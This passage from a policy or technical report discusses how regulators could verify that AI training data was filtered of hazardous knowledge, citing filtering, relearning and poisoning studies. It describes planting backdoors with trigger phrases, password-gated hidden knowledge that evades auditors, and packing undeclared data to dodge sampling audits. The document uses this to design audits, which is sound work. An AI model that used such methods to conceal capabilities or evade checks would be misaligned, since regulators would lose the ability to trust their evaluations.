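| *Deep Ignorance*, strictest filter | 868 multiple-choice questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strictest filter | 1,076 questions, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions on weapons | 33.7% | 30.8% |

The models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion weights. Filtering barely changed their average score on general tests, which went from 56.1% to 55.5%.

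Multiple-choice scores can overstate a model's knowledge. On the original exam, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Scoring each answer separately makes guessing even harder, and the filtered model did no better than chance when scored this way.

Small effects are hard to measure. An exam with 868 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is as large as the drop Chen and colleagues found. A regulator also won't normally have an unfiltered but otherwise identical version of a commercial model for comparison.

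Filtering has a larger effect on larger models, at least at the sizes tested so far. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous text and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. After document filtering, the largest model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents reduced that fraction to 1/7,000. Yet the document classifier had the higher F1 score on its own test, 0.941 against 0.894 for the token classifier, so F1 is a poor way to compare different kinds of filter. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also grew with size in models of up to 5 billion weights.

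A filter can work much less well on some topics than its average effect suggests. Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins from the training data of protein models and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. In the largest model, with 3 billion weights, the correlation between predictions and laboratory results fell by 0.124 on average for viral proteins. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A regulator should therefore ask for scores on each hazardous topic, along with an estimate of what an unfiltered model would score, because a low score shows little about the filter if the model would have done badly anyway.

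### Restoring what the filter removed

Anyone who has the weights can train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazard-related papers, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The computing is cheap, but suitable texts may be expensive. The exam and its accompanying collections of papers reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce.

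For protein models, the data is mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins for less than $80 of computing. A customer could also partly undo a filter using only data it would have allowed. Fine-tuning the filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of viral tests and 33% on another. The unfiltered model stayed ahead when fine-tuned in the same way.

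A model can also use hazardous information that it reads in a prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers had chosen questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so the result shows that filtered models can still extract facts from a prompt, but not that a search tool would enable them to guide laboratory work.

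### How much hazardous text is too much?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that a very small number of documents can change a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and tried to plant a backdoor in them. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training text included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

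This result doesn't show that 250 hazardous papers would teach a model to make a weapon. The poisoned documents all taught one simple association with a trigger that ordinary text almost never contains, so little else in the training data competed with it. To learn a body of knowledge, a model has to connect many facts, most of which appear in only a few documents. The result may be more relevant to a single crucial fact that hundreds of documents repeat.

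Three other studies varied the amount of unwanted text that a filter missed, all using harmless substitutes for hazardous material.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazardous material. They let the filter miss a chosen share of the Spanish text, starting at 1%. The model's Spanish improved quickly as soon as a little text got through. At 1%, the filter missed about 7 million tokens, close to the 5 million that a filter with 95% recall would leave in the running example. But those 7 million tokens were 0.6% of the small model's training text, while 5 million would be 0.00005% of the example corpus.

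Roland and colleagues filtered four technical subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, out of the training data for a model with 800 million weights. In one test, half the data had no labels, so the filter missed about 20 million tokens per subject. The model was as good at those subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data was 85% of the way through its training. Some of that ability would have come from general text even with a perfect filter.

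Rathi and Radford added random errors to their classifier's labels. A few extra errors did a lot of harm when the labels were good, but much less when they were already bad. The last few percentage points of recall may therefore matter most. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

These studies leave open whether the amount of missed text matters more than its share of the training data. Shilov and colleagues infer from the backdoor results that the amount matters more, which would mean that filters must become more accurate as models grow. Rathi and Radford's results with medical text suggest otherwise. They used the same classifiers for all their models, so the larger ones, which trained on more data, also received more of the missed text. Filtering still worked better on the larger models. But the researchers warn that much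 larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that get through.

Counting documents is a crude measure because some passages affect what a model learns far more than others. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing what a model learned back to its training text, fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on hazard-related papers. Leaving out the tokens the software ranked as most influential increased the model's error on the biology exam 21 times as much as leaving out random tokens.

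The next table compares some of these amounts with what an audit could find in the running example. The reading column applies to hazardous documents in the declared dataset, and the replay column applies to undeclared documents that a developer packs into as few steps as possible.

| Hazardous text | Random documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that replaying 1% of steps misses it |
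|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, enough for a backdoor | 120 million | 99% |
| 5,000 documents, left by a filter with 95% recall | 6 million | 99% |
| 85,000 documents, enough to restore biology to a small filtered model | about 350,000 | 91% |
| 305,000 documents, the most that a *Deep Ignorance* model needed | about 100,000 | 73% |

The last two amounts come from fine-tuning, where the model is trained on the hazardous text all at once, so they are only a rough guide to pretraining. Still, amounts that could plausibly matter are small enough for sampling-based audits to miss.

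Packing may make the developer's documents less effective. When Souly and colleagues put many poisoned documents into the same training step, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model has to see poisoned documents in a certain number of separate steps. If the same is true of knowledge, the developer would have to spread its documents across more steps, and replay would be more likely to include one of them.

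Attested hardware doesn't rely on sampling, but it would do nothing about the 5,000 documents that the filter wrongly approved.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A filter checks a document's visible content, but text written by a model may carry more than that. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too.

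*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found a similar effect with ordinary prose. Training a student model on faithful paraphrases by a teacher model that preferred dolphins raised the student's own preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points. The increase was nearly as large when the text contradicted the preference, and filtering the paraphrases for content did not prevent it.

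This is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge could get past a filter in the same way, because a preference for dolphins is much simpler than a laboratory method. The effect is also best established when teacher and student are copies of the same model, and results for different models are mixed. If it is an artefact of LoRA, as the first paper's title says, it may not occur in pretraining. Still, the effect is a further reason to require certificates for teacher models, and *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it.

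Training on false text can also raise a model's scores on hazardous questions. *Deep Ignorance* trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This was meant to make the models harder to retrain, but their scores often went up. The paper suggests that the texts may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

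### Testing a filter on hidden documents

A regulator can test a filter on documents chosen after the developer has committed to it, but if the developer proves the results itself, it sees those documents. An attested program could hide them from the developer. The regulator would encrypt hazardous documents and harmless ones on similar subjects and send them to the program, which would report only how many of each kind the committed filter rejected. The verifier would also check that the filter's hash matches the one in the certificate for the real filter job. The regulator could then reuse the documents, provided nobody has broken into the hardware.

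If the filter catches 950 of 1,000 hazardous documents, its recall on documents of that kind is probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. In the running example, that would leave between 3,600 and 6,400 hazardous documents in the training data. As with any secret filter, the test would miss an exception that depends on a string only the developer knows.

The hardest part is choosing the documents. The failure Chen and colleagues reported suggests that synthetic documents are not enough. Random documents from the raw corpus would be realistic, but only one in 100,000 would be hazardous. Inspectors could instead search the committed raw corpus for hazardous documents using methods that don't depend on the filter, such as following citations from known hazardous papers, and then count how many of those documents the filter had removed.

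The test should also cover different kinds of writing. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to rewrite its labelled documents as lectures, exams and articles, because almost all those available were scientific papers. A regulator could do the same and add translations.

### Would testing the model be enough?

A program in attested hardware could also load the certified weights, test the model on hidden questions and sign its score for each topic. zkLLMPoT could prove a related result, the model's loss on the auditor's texts, without relying on the hardware.

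Some might argue that such tests make proofs about data unnecessary, because the public cares about what a model can do and tests measure that directly. Tests would also detect knowledge that came from documents the filter missed, from a teacher model or from the model's own inferences, and the verifier wouldn't need any record of the training run.

The main objection is that a model can fail a test even if it has the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. The models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, so they looked slightly safer. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The hazardous knowledge quickly came back in the models with circuit breaking, but the filtered models' scores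 did not change.

As part of the test, a verifier with access to the weights could fine-tune a copy of the model and measure how fast the knowledge returns. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from models with 254 million weights, a model that had unlearned the subject after training needed 13 million tokens of text to recover it, while filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. But in the largest models that Rathi and Radford tested, relearning took only 1.5 times as long after document filtering as after the same unlearning method. With a difference that small, a regulator might not be able to tell a filtered model from an unlearned one.

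Fine-tuning tests can also miss knowledge that a developer has deliberately hidden. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A developer could train a model to answer hazardous questions only after a certain password, which an auditor would be unlikely to guess. More generally, a failed attempt to bring out dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

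Capability tests probably deserve more weight for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the regulator can repeat them and the developer can withdraw the model. Evidence about the data is worth more before an open-weight release, because outsiders will then have years to try methods that the testers didn't think of. This evidence also helps when a model does unexpectedly well on a test of hazardous knowledge. If the developer can show that the training run used only the filtered dataset, investigators can concentrate on what the filter missed, what the teacher models passed on and what the model worked out from permitted text.
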